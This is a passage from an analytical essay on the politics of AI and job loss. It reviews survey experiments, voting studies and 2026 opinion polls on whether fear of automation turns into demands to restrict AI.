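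Even if the estimate is right, it is weak evidence about job losses. If an insurer replaced fifty clerks with software and hired one specialist to run it, the measure would count the specialist's job advertisement but not the clerks' lost jobs. Antoniades and colleagues say that they captured an early stage, when educated workers were still benefiting, and that those workers could face a higher risk of displacement later. Their theory predicts that voters will punish the party in power if AI causes job losses.

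The result does not show that AI helps the left in general. Democrats held the presidency, so economic growth and the arrival of graduates would both have favoured them. Researchers could separate the two effects if AI hiring is strong before an election under a Republican president, when growth should help the Republicans and the arrival of graduates should help the Democrats.

### Workers who expect AI to help them

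In western Europe, exposure to AI seems to have pushed workers in a different political direction from exposure to robots. Lall (2025) notes that workers highly exposed to AI tend to expect it to raise their earnings and improve their job prospects, which gives them less reason to want the state to redistribute income. Using surveys and experiments, he found that workers in more exposed occupations were more favourable to the mainstream right and less favourable to redistribution, the left and the populist right, which increasingly supports welfare spending.

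These workers resemble the British winners from digital technology more than the European factory workers who turned to the radical right. But their attitudes depend on how they expect their own careers to go. If the pay rises they expect do not arrive, or employers begin to cut their jobs, the same exposure could start to push them towards supporting redistribution or the populist right.

Researchers disagree about which workers are exposed to AI. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (May 2026) compares current models of which occupations and sectors AI threatens and finds that their forecasts differ widely. A study that relies on one model may therefore count a worker as a winner when another model would count the same worker as a loser. The paper suggests that this uncertainty may explain why public opinion about AI's effects is unsettled. Workers who are unsure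 how exposed they are may also find it hard to vote on that basis.

The reaction of university graduates matters most, because earlier technology mostly helped them and AI may not. Knotz, in *Technological vulnerability among the higher-educated*, cites evidence that graduates increasingly face, and feel, a risk of losing work to technology. He raises the possibility that they will respond as less educated workers did, by moving towards right-wing populists.

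Young people, by contrast, may if anything turn left in response to AI. Antoniades and colleagues draw this suggestion from a 2025 study by Inglese, which treats the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 as a natural experiment and compares behaviour before and after it. One possible reason is that AI has made some firms more reluctant to hire beginners, as other research they cite shows. But everyone encountered ChatGPT at about the same time, and inflation, rising rents and the war in Gaza were also affecting young people's politics in those years. Young people could also move left without turning against AI. A graduate who cannot find a first job might want cheaper housing or a public jobs programme but not want to stop AI development.

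### Why these reactions do not add up to a vote against AI

An exposed worker might blame immigrants and vote for the right, conclude that nothing can be done and stay at home, or vote for the left in the hope of better benefits. Others, whose pay has risen because of AI, will support the government. Many of these reactions cancel out in an election result.

In a hypothetical town, 10,000 people vote, split evenly between left and right, and AI threatens the jobs of 1,000 of them. At the next election, 60 of the threatened workers switch from left to right, 40 switch from right to left, and 50 stay at home, half from each side. The right now has 4,995 votes and the left 4,955. AI has changed whether or how 150 people voted, 15% of those it threatened, but the right's share has risen by only 0.2 points and nobody has voted for a limit on AI.

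A politician might still bring these people together by giving them a common target. Nearly all the evidence that voters do not blame machines comes from elections in which no major candidate asked them to. The nearest exception is Andrew Yang, who centred his campaign for the 2020 Democratic presidential nomination on job losses from technology. Antoniades and colleagues cite his failure as a sign that the fear of such losses has little political force. But Yang mainly proposed to compensate people with a monthly payment, and he was a newcomer running against a former vice-president at a time when AI had barely affected office work. His defeat is weak evidence of how a well-known candidate would do by promising to stop employers from replacing people with AI.

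Such a candidate would have to persuade workers who blame immigrants that AI is the larger threat, and workers who don't vote that the government can do something about it. Young graduates who have moved to the left would have to want restrictions on AI as well as benefits. Researchers can test directly whether a few sentences about automation or AI can change people's minds on any of this.

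## Experiments that tell people about automation and AI

In a survey experiment, researchers split respondents into groups at random, give each group something different to read or do, and then ask everyone the same questions. Random assignment, which ordinary surveys lack, should make party loyalty and education about equal across the groups, so any large difference in the answers should come from what the groups read or did. Researchers can also describe the same layoff to every group and change only its cause, which they can't do with layoffs in real towns.

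### The same layoff with different causes

Di Tella and Rodrik (2020), in *Labour Market Shocks and the Demand for Trade Protection*, wrote a short news story about a clothing factory in a town called Creekstown, whose closure threatened 900 jobs. They showed it to Americans online in the summer of 2018 and kept 5,685 responses. Six groups each read a different reason for the closure, while a comparison group read about the factory's plans for the year, with no job losses. Everyone then chose what the federal government should do: nothing, give the workers financial assistance such as unemployment pay or training, or restrict clothing imports.

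When the story had no closure, 70% chose assistance and 9% chose import restrictions. The table gives the share of each group that chose import restrictions, adjusted for differences in background and politics.

| Reason for the closure | Chose import restrictions |
|---|---|
| No closure (comparison group) | 9% |
| Mistakes by management | 10% |
| New technology | 14% |
| Falling demand for the product | 15% |
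| Production moving to France | 23% |
| Production moving to Cambodia | 29% |
| Production moving to Cambodia, with labour abuses there | 29% |

The workers' loss was the same in every version, but a move to Cambodia raised the demand for protection by 20 points and a new machine raised it by 5. The French version and the first Cambodian version differed only in the name of the country.

Only the story about bad management clearly raised support for assistance. The technology story may have raised it slightly, and the trade stories lowered it. Di Tella and Rodrik suggest that people did not want to reward incompetent managers with tariffs, which help the employer as well as the workers. That reluctance might not stop people from supporting limits on automation when a firm replaces its clerks with software, because such limits restrain the employer.

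The technology story raised support for import restrictions, which is odd because tariffs do not stop machines. Wu (2023), in *Restrict foreigners, not robots*, found the same tendency to respond to a technological threat with measures against foreigners. But import restrictions were the only kind of protection offered in the factory experiment, so respondents who wanted to stop the machines could not say so. They also had to pick a single answer, so any increase in support for import restrictions meant that fewer people chose assistance or doing nothing.

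Chaudoin and Mangini (2021), in *Why Populists Neglect Automation*, avoided both problems. In autumn 2020 they had 3,154 Americans each read one of four versions of an article about layoffs at a General Motors plant in Michigan. The jobs moved abroad in the first version and to another American state in the second. Machines from American firms replaced the workers in the third, and machines from firms in Europe and Asia replaced them in the fourth. Respondents then rated three measures from 0 to 100: higher unemployment benefits, tariffs on cars, and rules limiting a company's ability to replace workers with automation.

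Only the story about the move abroad clearly raised the total of the three ratings, by about 10 points on an average of roughly 180 out of 300. Chaudoin and Mangini focused more on how people divided their support among the three policies. Someone who rates benefits 60, tariffs 50 and limits on automation 40 puts 40% of her support into benefits. After the story about American machines, people put 39.5% of their support into benefits and 28.2% into limits on automation. After the story about foreign machines, the share for benefits was 2.1 percentage points lower and the share for limits was 2.3 points higher.

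Chaudoin and Mangini's explanation is economic nationalism, by which they mean a wish for the country to be self-sufficient. Imports take jobs and make the country depend on foreigners, so a nationalist has two reasons to want a tariff. American machines also take jobs, but they strengthen an industry in which the United States leads, so a nationalist hesitates to restrict them and would rather compensate the workers. That reason to hesitate does not apply to foreign machines.

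The differences are small. Making the machines foreign raised agreement with limits on automation by four or five points on the 100-point scale, by a rough calculation from the published averages. The true effect may be somewhat larger, because only 63% of respondents could afterwards pick the cause of the layoffs from a list. Limits on automation had moderate support even when the machines were American, with an average rating of about 50.

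If the explanation is right, Americans will be more reluctant to restrict AI than Europeans, for whom most of the leading systems are foreign. But European governments control only part of what frontier AI needs, so demand for limits might be strongest where limits would do least to slow AI development. American opinion could change if Chinese systems began to take American jobs. Chaudoin and Mangini expect an influx of foreign technology to lead nationalists to support limits on automation in general, including domestic automation.

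In a third experiment, Baccini, Ciobanu and Pelc (2025), in *The source of economic shocks matters for their political outcomes*, asked 3,500 Americans to imagine that a company in their area was laying off 1,000 employees. The reason was a move abroad, new technology or bankruptcy. People then rated, from 0 to 10, how strongly they agreed that political leaders should prevent the layoffs. Compared with bankruptcy, they rated their agreement 0.85 points higher when the cause was technology and 1.42 points higher when it was a move abroad.

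The fieldwork ended in January 2022, so Americans already thought politicians should do something about machines replacing workers months before ChatGPT appeared. This qualifies the finding by Chugunova and colleagues that people see layoffs from automation as more inevitable, and government as less able to help, because people can doubt that leaders are able to act and still believe that they should.

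Baccini and colleagues also asked what kind of leader would be best at preventing such layoffs. When the layoffs came from a move abroad, people became slightly more favourable, by 0.23 points out of 10, to politicians who ignore the rules, accept the use of force or help their own constituents at others' expense. Automation led people to demand action but had no detectable effect on their views of such politicians.

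### Warnings about automation in general

These stories describe one closure, but a campaign against AI would more likely warn of losses across the economy. The political scientist Baobao Zhang tested such warnings in three experiments. She reasoned that people might blame trade and immigration because they do not know how many jobs machines take. If so, telling them should reduce their hostility to foreigners and raise support for preparing workers for new technology. Berkman Klein Center's *No rage against machines* (2019) quotes her conclusion that greater awareness "did not decrease opposition to globalization" or raise support for such preparation. According to Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019), people kept their views on immigration and trade even when shown evidence that automation was by far the greater risk to jobs.

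*Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) notes in its review of the research that Zhang's information did change what respondents believed about the risk of automation, both to jobs in general and to their own. It did not change the policies they wanted.

In a later experiment, Menon and Zhang gave 2,440 Americans forecasts in which AI's job losses arrived by 2026, 2030 or 2060. The forecasts had little effect on the policies people favoured.

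An average effect of zero can also hide people moving in opposite directions. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024), in *The End of Work Feels Near*, surveyed Americans and Germans and found that a majority saw digital technology as a major threat to total employment, while only a quarter were concerned about their own prospects. The researchers then gave some respondents scientific findings on the likely effects of automation, which reduced their fears. The information also shifted the policies they wanted, but in opposite directions depending on what they had believed beforehand. An information campaign that reassures voters can therefore increase support for intervention among some and reduce it among others, and the national average may hardly change.

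The clearest early sign that people want protection from technology itself came from Spain. For *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences*, Gallego, Kuo and colleagues (2022) surveyed 3,100 working-age Spaniards in late 2018. To put technology on people's minds before the policy questions, they asked a third of the sample whether technological change would be good or bad for their own future job opportunities. They mentioned that it can destroy jobs and create them, but did not give a warning. Another third answered similar questions about trade. The rest answered questions about environmental threats to jobs or went straight to the policy questions.

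Gallego and colleagues concluded that workers worried about technology wanted the government to slow its adoption, and found little sign that they wanted more generous benefits. The wording of the questions may have contributed to this, because respondents were asked whether they favoured higher spending on unemployment benefits "if it means raising taxes", but the question about slowing technology included no trade-off. Respondents might have been less keen to slow technology if they had been asked to weigh it against slower wage growth.

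Only about 19% of those asked expected technology to harm their own prospects. In the group that had answered no preparatory questions, 66% wanted the government to speed up the adoption of new technology at work and fewer than 5% wanted to slow it down. Support for slowing it down could therefore double without mattering much in an election. By contrast, most Americans already say that AI is developing too fast.

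### Doing the work with ChatGPT

In July 2023, Haslberger and colleagues tested how using AI, rather than just reading about it, affects people's views. They gave 1,041 British adults three office tasks: improving an email about a workplace dispute, judging which of two opposing texts was more persuasive, and answering questions about a difficult passage. They encouraged 504 of them, chosen at random, to use ChatGPT and asked the other 537 not to. They had registered in advance their predictions that people who saw what the software could do would fear more for their jobs, think worse of AI and want more support from the government.

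Only the last prediction came true. People who had used ChatGPT were 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to see AI as beneficial, to themselves or in general. They were 7 to 10 points less likely to call it a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit its use. On average they were no more worried about losing their jobs, but they were clearly more supportive of government training for anyone who wants it, slightly more supportive of unemployment benefits and guaranteed jobs, and placed themselves further to the left.

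Haslberger and colleagues infer that the users expected to benefit from AI themselves but thought others would not, and supported help for those people out of concern for them. The researchers call this sociotropic, but they mean concern for others, which is narrower than judging by the state of the country. They did not preregister this explanation or ask questions that measured concern for others, and they say further research should test it.

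Some of their own results point towards self-interest. The survey asked about the fear of losing a job to a machine and the fear of losing one to a person with better technological skills. The second fear rose among some respondents and fell among others, which the average did not show.

| Group | Feared losing job to a more skilled person: without ChatGPT | With ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| No university degree | 6% | 14% |
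| University degree | 11% | 8% |
| Men | 8% | 10% |
| Women | 13% | 7% |

People without degrees became more afraid after using ChatGPT, and their support for government help also grew most. Among graduates, the only clear change was on training. Men became slightly more worried and raised their support for unemployment benefits by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale, while women became less worried and lowered theirs by the same amount. These changes are roughly what we would expect if people wanted insurance against their own risks, but the groups are small, so some of the changes may be due to chance. Women also moved to the left as much as men did, although their fears had eased, which fits the researchers' account better.

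The researchers also asked people to write what mattered most in dealing with AI's effects on work. They first removed 38 answers that ChatGPT had probably written, 37 of them from the group that had been using it. In the remaining answers, the ChatGPT users wrote slightly less about job losses and the need for the government to respond to them, and slightly more about the limitations of AI. One would expect the reverse if worry for other workers had driven their policy views.

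The experiment's age also matters, because participants used the ChatGPT of mid-2023 for short pieces of text and learned that a chatbot could help with an email. Of these participants, 23% had an account they said they never used. An office worker who today watches an AI system complete a whole assignment may draw a different conclusion about her job. The experiment still shows that people who find AI useful can become less willing to restrict it, at least while it looks like an assistant.

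### Jobs weighed against prices

All of these experiments change one thing at a time, but AI may affect an economy in several ways at once, such as by eliminating jobs and making goods cheaper. To learn how people weigh these effects against each other, researchers use a conjoint experiment, in which they randomly vary several features of a described situation at the same time.

Suppose a survey describes a company that adopts AI. Its workforce either shrinks or grows, and its prices either rise or fall. Each respondent sees one of the four combinations at random and says whether she approves. The approval rates in this made-up example are:

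| | Prices rise | Prices fall |
|---|---|---|
| Workforce shrinks | 20% | 35% |
| Workforce grows | 50% | 65% |

Researchers find the effect of jobs by averaging over prices. Approval is 27.5% when the workforce shrinks and 57.5% when it grows, a difference of 30 points. Averaging over jobs gives an effect of 15 points for prices, so cheaper goods make up for only half of the approval lost when the workforce shrinks. Researchers can also calculate the effects separately for Democrats and Republicans to see whether the parties weigh jobs and prices differently. The method makes it harder for people to give the answer they think the researcher wants, because they cannot see which feature is under study.

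*Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Globalization* (Magistro, Borwein and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 6,000 Americans and Canadians to work out when voters will accept AI and when they will want protection from it. The survey presented trade-offs between jobs and prices, for both generative AI and offshoring. Pollsters often ask whether AI will reduce the number of jobs, but seldom ask what people would accept in exchange.

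In earlier experiments in four countries, Magistro, Loewen and colleagues told people about the trade-offs of automation (*Attitudes toward automation and the demand for policies addressing job loss*, 2024). Information about prices affected whether people thought automation was fair, but had little effect on the policies they wanted in response to job loss. So an AI company that advertises lower prices may improve its reputation and still face the same policy demands. Its opponents may also find that a growing sense of unfairness does not produce new demands.

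### A politician's speech about AI

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, ran the largest experiment on what happens when a politician takes up automation and AI, with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Three groups each read a different version of a three-paragraph statement by a fictitious politician. The pessimistic version predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers from automation and AI. The optimistic version predicted growth and new jobs, and promised to support the technology. The third version combined the two. Participants had to answer questions about the text correctly before they could continue. A fourth group read no statement.

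In that fourth group, 66% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs and 64% thought politicians should intervene on automation and AI. The pessimistic statement raised demand for intervention by 6.7 percentage points, the balanced one raised it by 4 points, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6 points.

This result is the best experimental evidence that a message about the whole economy can raise demand for intervention without frightening people about their own jobs. Respondents estimated how likely they were to lose their job to automation or AI within five years, and the statements did not significantly change their estimates. Battiston and colleagues therefore describe the concern as sociotropic. Their experiment supports that description better than the British one does, because the treatment concerned the whole economy. But the pessimistic statement also contained a politician's promise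 to intervene, which may itself have led some readers to want intervention.

"Intervention" is a broad term, and the answers about specific policies show a weaker pattern. People could choose any number of nine policies. All three statements, even the optimistic one, slightly raised support for regulation, redistribution and education, perhaps because any mention of the subject leads people to choose more policies. Support for a robot tax did differ between readers of the pessimistic and optimistic statements, so the message had some effect on views of a policy that would restrain the technology.

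Battiston and colleagues also measured willingness to act, by writing three real petitions on Change.org, one to match each statement. Respondents could say that they wanted to sign one, then follow a link at the end of the survey to do so. The optimistic statement reduced the share willing to sign any petition by 3 points, and the balanced statement reduced it by 3.5. The researchers' conclusion that making AI a political issue reduces people's readiness to act is too broad, because the pessimistic statement, the kind of message opponents of AI would use, raised the demand for intervention and had no significant effect on willingness to sign.

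The petitions also show a large gap between opinion and action. Almost 43% of respondents said they intended to sign, but about 3% did. Of those who signed, 52% chose the balanced petition, 36% the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one. So roughly one respondent in a hundred signed the pessimistic petition, to protect workers from AI, even though the survey had kept them thinking about the subject and given them a link. Battiston and colleagues point out that even 3% of a country's population is millions of people. But real campaigns would have to find those people first.

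The messages seem to have moved people towards the middle. The pessimistic and balanced statements raised concern about job losses mostly among optimists, and the optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention only among pessimists. Battiston and colleagues think this helps explain why parties have left AI alone, since a party gains more from an issue that divides the public sharply. Their reasoning is plausible for late 2024, but it would fail once a party took a clear position. Voters would then hear the message from a side they already trusted or distrusted, whereas the fictitious politician in the experiment had no party.

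About two months later, the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the respondents again and found no remaining difference between the groups in the policies they wanted. If the four groups were about equal in size, each had about 750 people, and the margin of error on a difference between two of them was about 5 points. An effect as large as the original 6.7 points would probably have shown up, but one a third that size could have gone unnoticed. Donald Trump had also won the presidential election and the German government had fallen in the meantime, so people had much else to think about.

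### Watching AI do one's own work

Battiston and colleagues describe an experiment by Anelli and colleagues (2025) in which workers watched a video, made for their occupation, of a language model performing the task they do most often. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to a personal threat. A speech about the economy leaves listeners unsure whether they will be among the losers, and the video removes most of that doubt. The video affected support for policies that restrict technology, such as a tax on automation and the regulation of AI, but not support for ordinary redistribution.

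This result agrees with the one from Spain, where worried workers wanted to slow technology and showed little interest in benefits. It contrasts with the British one, where people who had used AI as an assistant became less willing to limit it and more willing to spend on training. The British participants finished a task with the software's help, while workers in this experiment watched it do the task without them. Opinion on restricting AI may therefore depend on which experience becomes more common at work, and it could change quickly in an occupation where AI goes from helping workers to replacing them.

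Forecasts that rely only on beliefs about the country also need qualifying. Battiston and colleagues changed people's demands without changing their sense of personal risk, while Anelli and colleagues did so through personal risk. Both kinds of concern seem to matter, but concern about personal risk appears to lead more directly to demands for limits on the technology, while concern about the country appears to lead to a vaguer wish for politicians to do something.

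People think politicians should prevent layoffs caused by machines, but they reward a candidate who promises this less than one who promises to keep jobs from going abroad. In an experiment that Battiston and colleagues also summarise, Borwein and colleagues (2024) compared how people responded to candidates who promised to protect workers from different threats. Automation and AI did not increase support for such candidates in the way that offshoring did. The automation stories showed the same weakness at an earlier step between economic fear and political backlash.

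Most of the studies behind this conclusion were done before any large loss of office jobs to AI. Voters who have never met anyone replaced by software have little reason to choose a candidate over the issue. By contrast, offshoring had been closing factories and featuring in campaign speeches for decades when respondents read about it, so a single sentence could remind them of a story they already knew.

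### What a paragraph cannot reproduce

An experiment measures the effect of one more message on people who have already heard many. In the three-country study, two-thirds of the comparison group already expected AI to reduce jobs, so the pessimistic statement could bring that belief only to the remaining third. If it persuaded half of them, or 17% of the sample, and holding the belief makes a person 40 percentage points more likely to want intervention, the average would rise by 0.17 × 40, or 6.8 points, about what the researchers found. An effect that looks modest could therefore reflect a strong link between fear for the country and the demand for action. It could also reflect a weak link and a very persuasive statement, and the published averages are not enough to determine which.

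Surveys cannot fully reproduce a real economic shock. The effects of layoffs last for months, and the people who lose their jobs include neighbours and cousins. Newspapers keep covering the story, and unions and candidates tell people whom to blame. Haslberger and colleagues cite research in which real exposure to technology changed behaviour but information alone often did not. The recession of 2007 to 2009 also turned Americans against trade, although few of them blamed trade for it. A survey paragraph about unemployment would probably not have that effect.

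Another difficulty is that if AI caused heavy job losses, the comparison group, which reads no message, would see them too. An experiment run that month might show no effect from its message, because everyone had already reacted.

Some features of experiments can exaggerate the effect of political messages. Participants in the three-country study had to read the whole statement and pass a test on it, and most of them heard only one side. Voters skip political messages, and in a campaign opponents would answer every warning about AI with arguments about growth, cheaper goods or competition with China. Answering a survey is also easier than acting, and while 43% said they meant to sign a petition, only 3% signed one.

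The distortions affect different steps between job loss and voting, and they do not cancel out neatly. Short messages probably understate how much a long and visible loss of jobs would raise demand for limits on AI. They are more likely to overstate how much of that demand would affect votes, because a voter has to rank AI against everything else she cares about.

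## Polls on AI: fear for the country, less fear for oneself

In polls about AI and jobs, more people fear for the country than for themselves. The gap was 70% to 30% in Quinnipiac University's March poll, but its size depends a good deal on how pollsters ask the questions, and its political meaning depends on why it exists.

### Two questions to the same people

The gap is older than ChatGPT. Arntz and colleagues found it in early 2019 among Americans and Germans whom they had given no information about automation.

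Besides Quinnipiac, two organisations asked the same people both questions in 2026. King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026) covers 2,000 people in the United Kingdom, 1,215 of them in work. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, reports two rounds of interviews with a panel of American adults, 1,241 of whom took part in both. The centre asked about people's own jobs in the first round and about jobs in general in the second.

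| Survey | Place, date and sample | Fear for the country | Fear for one's own job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arntz and colleagues | US and Germany, February–March 2019; 5,147 people in the labour force | Expect digital technology to raise unemployment: over 50% | Concerned about becoming unemployed within five years: over 25% |
| Quinnipiac University | US, 19–23 March 2026; 1,397 adults, 800 in work | Expect AI to decrease job opportunities "for people": 70% | Workers concerned that AI may make their job obsolete: 30% |
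| King's College London | UK, 16–22 April 2026; 2,000 people, 1,215 in work | Workers worried about the economic impact of job losses caused by AI: 69% | Workers worried about AI replacing their own job: 38% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | US, February–March 2026 (1,330 adults) and June–July 2026 (1,320 adults) | Expect AI to have a negative impact on "employment and jobs" over ten years: 58% | Worried about losing their job or some of their hours: 29% of all adults |

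The last figure makes the gap look wider than it is, because 30% of the adults in that survey were not working and had no job to worry about. Among the other 70%, 41% were worried (29 ÷ 70), which cuts the gap from 29 points to 17.

The British gap also shrinks with a different question. The question in the table assumes that jobs will be lost and asks whether people worry about the economic impact. When the King's researchers asked whether AI would eliminate more jobs than it creates, 54% of workers said it would eliminate far more and cause widespread unemployment. That is 16 points above the share who feared for their own job, a gap about half the size of the one in the table.

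The widest gap comes from two separate Gallup surveys. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 79% of adults expect AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next ten years. In its survey of employees, Gallup found that only 18% thought AI or automation was likely to eliminate their own job within five years. The 61-point gap partly reflects different samples and periods, and a stricter question about one's own job.

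Both fears are growing. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of Americans who said AI would reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026, and the share of workers concerned about their own job rose from 21% to 30%. Personal fear grew faster in relative terms, by about 43% compared with 25%. Gallup's 18% was up from 15% a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Why are workers resisting AI* (2026).

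Americans increasingly expect AI to reduce jobs, though their general unease about it has not grown. Pew Research Center (2026) found 52% more concerned than excited about AI in daily life this June, the same as in 2023. But 71% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. The increase was largest among the young. *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports a rise from 61% to 73% among people under 30, and from 58% to 63% among those 65 and over.

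### How the wording changes the answer

In 2026, four American pollsters asked how AI would affect the number of jobs, and 58%, 65%, 71% and 79% of respondents expected harm. CBS News (2026) got 65% when it asked whether AI would increase, decrease or have no impact on the number of jobs available in the country, without specifying a time frame. Annenberg, which got 58%, let people answer that the good and bad effects would be equal, and 23% did. That answer suits someone who expects AI to destroy many jobs and create about as many.

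Offering a middle answer changes the results even more when a poll asks about AI in general. Nearly everyone took a side in an October poll, with 57% of Americans calling AI bad for society and 42% calling it good, according to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026). Annenberg let respondents say that AI's effect on the United States would be equally positive and negative, and 35% did, while 39% expected a negative effect and 18% a positive one. Gallup also found that 39% thought AI does more harm than good, while 52% said it does equal amounts of each. A large share of the 57% in the October poll may therefore have mixed feelings and still be open to persuasion by either side of a campaign.

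In the same October poll, 49% called AI's effect on themselves bad, only 8 points fewer than called it bad for society. The gap is much wider on jobs, probably because people asked about AI as a whole also think of chatbots, homework and fake videos.

Results vary more when polls ask people about their own jobs. The Center Square's *70% of Americans 'concerned' AI will take jobs* (2026) reports that 70% of 2,585 registered voters were concerned that AI could replace their own jobs, over twice Quinnipiac's figure. But the voters may have been thinking of workers in general, since many registered voters are retired and the article's chart is headed "Concerns About AI Replacing Workers". If so, the 70% belongs with the national figures and doesn't show that the gap between national and personal fear has closed.

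In June, Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) reported that 53% feared AI could put them or someone in their household out of work. The poll surveyed 4,531 adults, according to *Over half of Americans fear AI job loss as public anxiety rises*. The figure is not evidence that personal fear has jumped since March. If 30% of workers fear for their own job, and fears within a couple are independent, the chance that at least one of two working partners is afraid is 1 − 0.7², or 51%. Partners probably share their fears more than that, and many households have one worker or none, so workers' fears for their own jobs would account for less than 51%. To reach 53%, some people must have been more worried about a husband, wife or child than that person was.

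Questions about the country usually look ten or twenty years ahead, while questions about oneself often concern the job one has now. Fox News asked employed voters about both their current job and their long-term career. For their current job, 51% called AI a good thing and 39% a bad thing. For their long-term career, 43% said good and 48% bad. Some of the gap between fear for the country and fear for oneself therefore comes from the difference in time frame. In Pew Research Center's *U.S. Workers Are More Worried Than Hopeful About Future AI Use* (2025), about a third of workers surveyed in October 2024 expected AI to bring them fewer job opportunities "in the long run", well before Quinnipiac's figure for current jobs reached 30%. The longer time frame may also explain that result.

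### What people think AI will do to the economy

Many Americans expect AI to make the country richer without creating more jobs. The Axios and CivicScience survey that Berkowitz reported on in October asked over 7,300 adults about six possible effects or views of AI, and scored each by subtracting negative answers from positive ones. Faster economic growth scored +10, and more jobs scored −30.4. Berkowitz describes this as a difference between AI's collective and individual effects, but economic growth and the number of jobs are both features of the national economy.

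Polls that ask only about "the economy" can miss much of people's grievance against AI. In early spring, Annenberg found that 38% of respondents expected AI to harm the economy. In the summer, it found that 58% expected AI to harm employment.

People also doubt that the gains will reach them. In the King's survey, 65% of the public thought the economic benefits of AI would go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies, and 7% thought they would be shared fairly across society. Asked what companies will do with the money AI saves, 59% expected them to buy more AI and 15% expected them to hire people for new roles.

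Sophie Borwein, Beatrice Magistro and three colleagues looked for the wider theories behind answers like these. For *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, they asked 6,056 Americans and Canadians how AI would affect matters such as prices, product quality, wages and hiring. They then used latent class analysis, which finds groups of people who answer many questions in a similar pattern. If people who expect less hiring also tend to expect lower wages and worse products, the method groups them as one type and estimates each person's chance of belonging to it.

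Magistro (2026), in *Mapping the Mindsets*, identifies four types of respondents, though the abstract doesn't give the percentage in each. Complementers think AI will help workers do their jobs, Substituters think it will replace them, Skeptics doubt it will have the effects its promoters promise, and Uncertains are undecided. Substituters were more likely to support automation taxes, heavy regulation of AI and immigration restrictions. Dolan (2026), in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, reports that people hopeful about AI preferred help with adapting, such as retraining and education funding.

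The Substituters' list is awkward for American parties because it combines immigration restrictions, a Republican cause, with taxes on companies that automate, which would suit Democrats better. Even people who already believe AI replaces workers want measures against foreigners too, much as readers of the story about new machines in a clothing factory came to favour import restrictions more.

The types predicted how people vote as well as which policies they wanted. In 2026 Democrats are gloomier about AI than Republicans. In Annenberg's summer survey, 66% of Democrats expected AI to harm employment, compared with 50% of Republicans. The gap may be widening. *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI*, from the Energy Policy Institute at the University of Chicago (EPIC), describes a 2025 poll in which 38% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans expected AI to hurt the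 economy more than help it. Annenberg's figures for the economy in early 2026 were 45% and 30%, though the questions differed. But majorities in every party told ABC's pollsters that there was a high risk of AI eliminating many jobs.

Borwein and Magistro's survey took place in November 2023, and the sizes of their types may have changed since. The share of Americans who told Quinnipiac that AI will make little difference to job opportunities fell from 24% to 18% in the year to March 2026. Magistro and two colleagues have begun a two-year project to track Americans' beliefs, which could show whether the types change with events at work or with the party that holds the White House.

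Politicians may not share the public's view of how AI affects the economy. *Causal Beliefs about the Economic Effects of AI* compares 1,100 local politicians in Canada with 5,510 of their constituents. The politicians mostly thought technology helps workers and favoured long-term responses, whereas citizens were more likely to think it replaces workers and wanted protection from short-term harm. Differences in background did not explain this gap. But politicians were more sceptical of the economic benefits in places where earlier automation had been heavy. This suggests elected officials can resist public demand for some time, then change their minds once they see the effects in their own towns.

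Beliefs about one's own prospects also have political consequences, though not always the expected ones. *Linking artificial intelligence job exposure to expectations* (Green, Grant and colleagues, 2025) found that 10% of British workers expected to gain from AI at work and 24% expected to lose. These expectations only partly matched expert ratings of exposure, because education, sex, age and sector also mattered. The two groups supported redistribution to a similar degree but differed on immigration and on spending for education and training. Nearly two-thirds of workers expected neither to gain nor to lose, which limits how many votes personal hopes and fears can change at present.

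### What could produce the gap

The gap could arise from arithmetic alone, so it does not prove that people judge AI sociotropically. Suppose every worker believes that AI will eliminate one job in ten and that her own risk is average. All of them will say that there will be fewer jobs, and none will say that she is likely to lose hers. The gap is then 100 points, although no worker thinks she is safer than average or worries about anyone else.

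Optimism about oneself may widen this gap. The King's researchers asked half of their sample whether AI tools were making their own ability to think worse, and 27% said yes. They asked the other half about people in general, and 60% said yes. Excluding the 18% of the first group who said they did not use AI tools raises the 27% to only about a third. People may well be similarly optimistic about their own jobs.

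People do see risks to their own jobs, though. Arntz and colleagues found that in 2019 more people feared for their jobs than had jobs that researchers then thought machines could easily take over. Personal fear also varied by type of job in both countries. In Britain this spring, 45% of graduate workers feared that AI would replace them, compared with 34% of other workers, as one would expect of a technology that does office work. If optimism does hold personal fear down, bad news at work could raise it quickly, and the experiment with videos of AI doing people's own tasks suggests that people would then demand limits on AI.

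Media coverage seems a more likely source of these fears than personal experience. In the Quinnipiac poll, 71% of white-collar and 73% of blue-collar workers expected fewer job opportunities. If people were generalising from their own workplaces, we would expect office workers to be gloomier. When Gallup asked laid-off workers in early 2026 to explain in their own words why they had lost their jobs, only 1% gave AI or automation as the main reason.

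Yet in an August survey that Berkowitz mentions, more than a quarter of young adults said they had lost a job to AI or knew someone who had. Both results could be right. If one person in a hundred has lost a job to AI, and each young adult knows thirty people well enough to hear about it, the chance of knowing at least one of them is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or 26%. Many people can therefore hear about a few job losses through friends before the losses show up in layoff figures. Some of those friends will also be wrong that AI was the cause.

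A belief taken from the news can still be the basis of sociotropic judgement, though it may fade when the coverage does.

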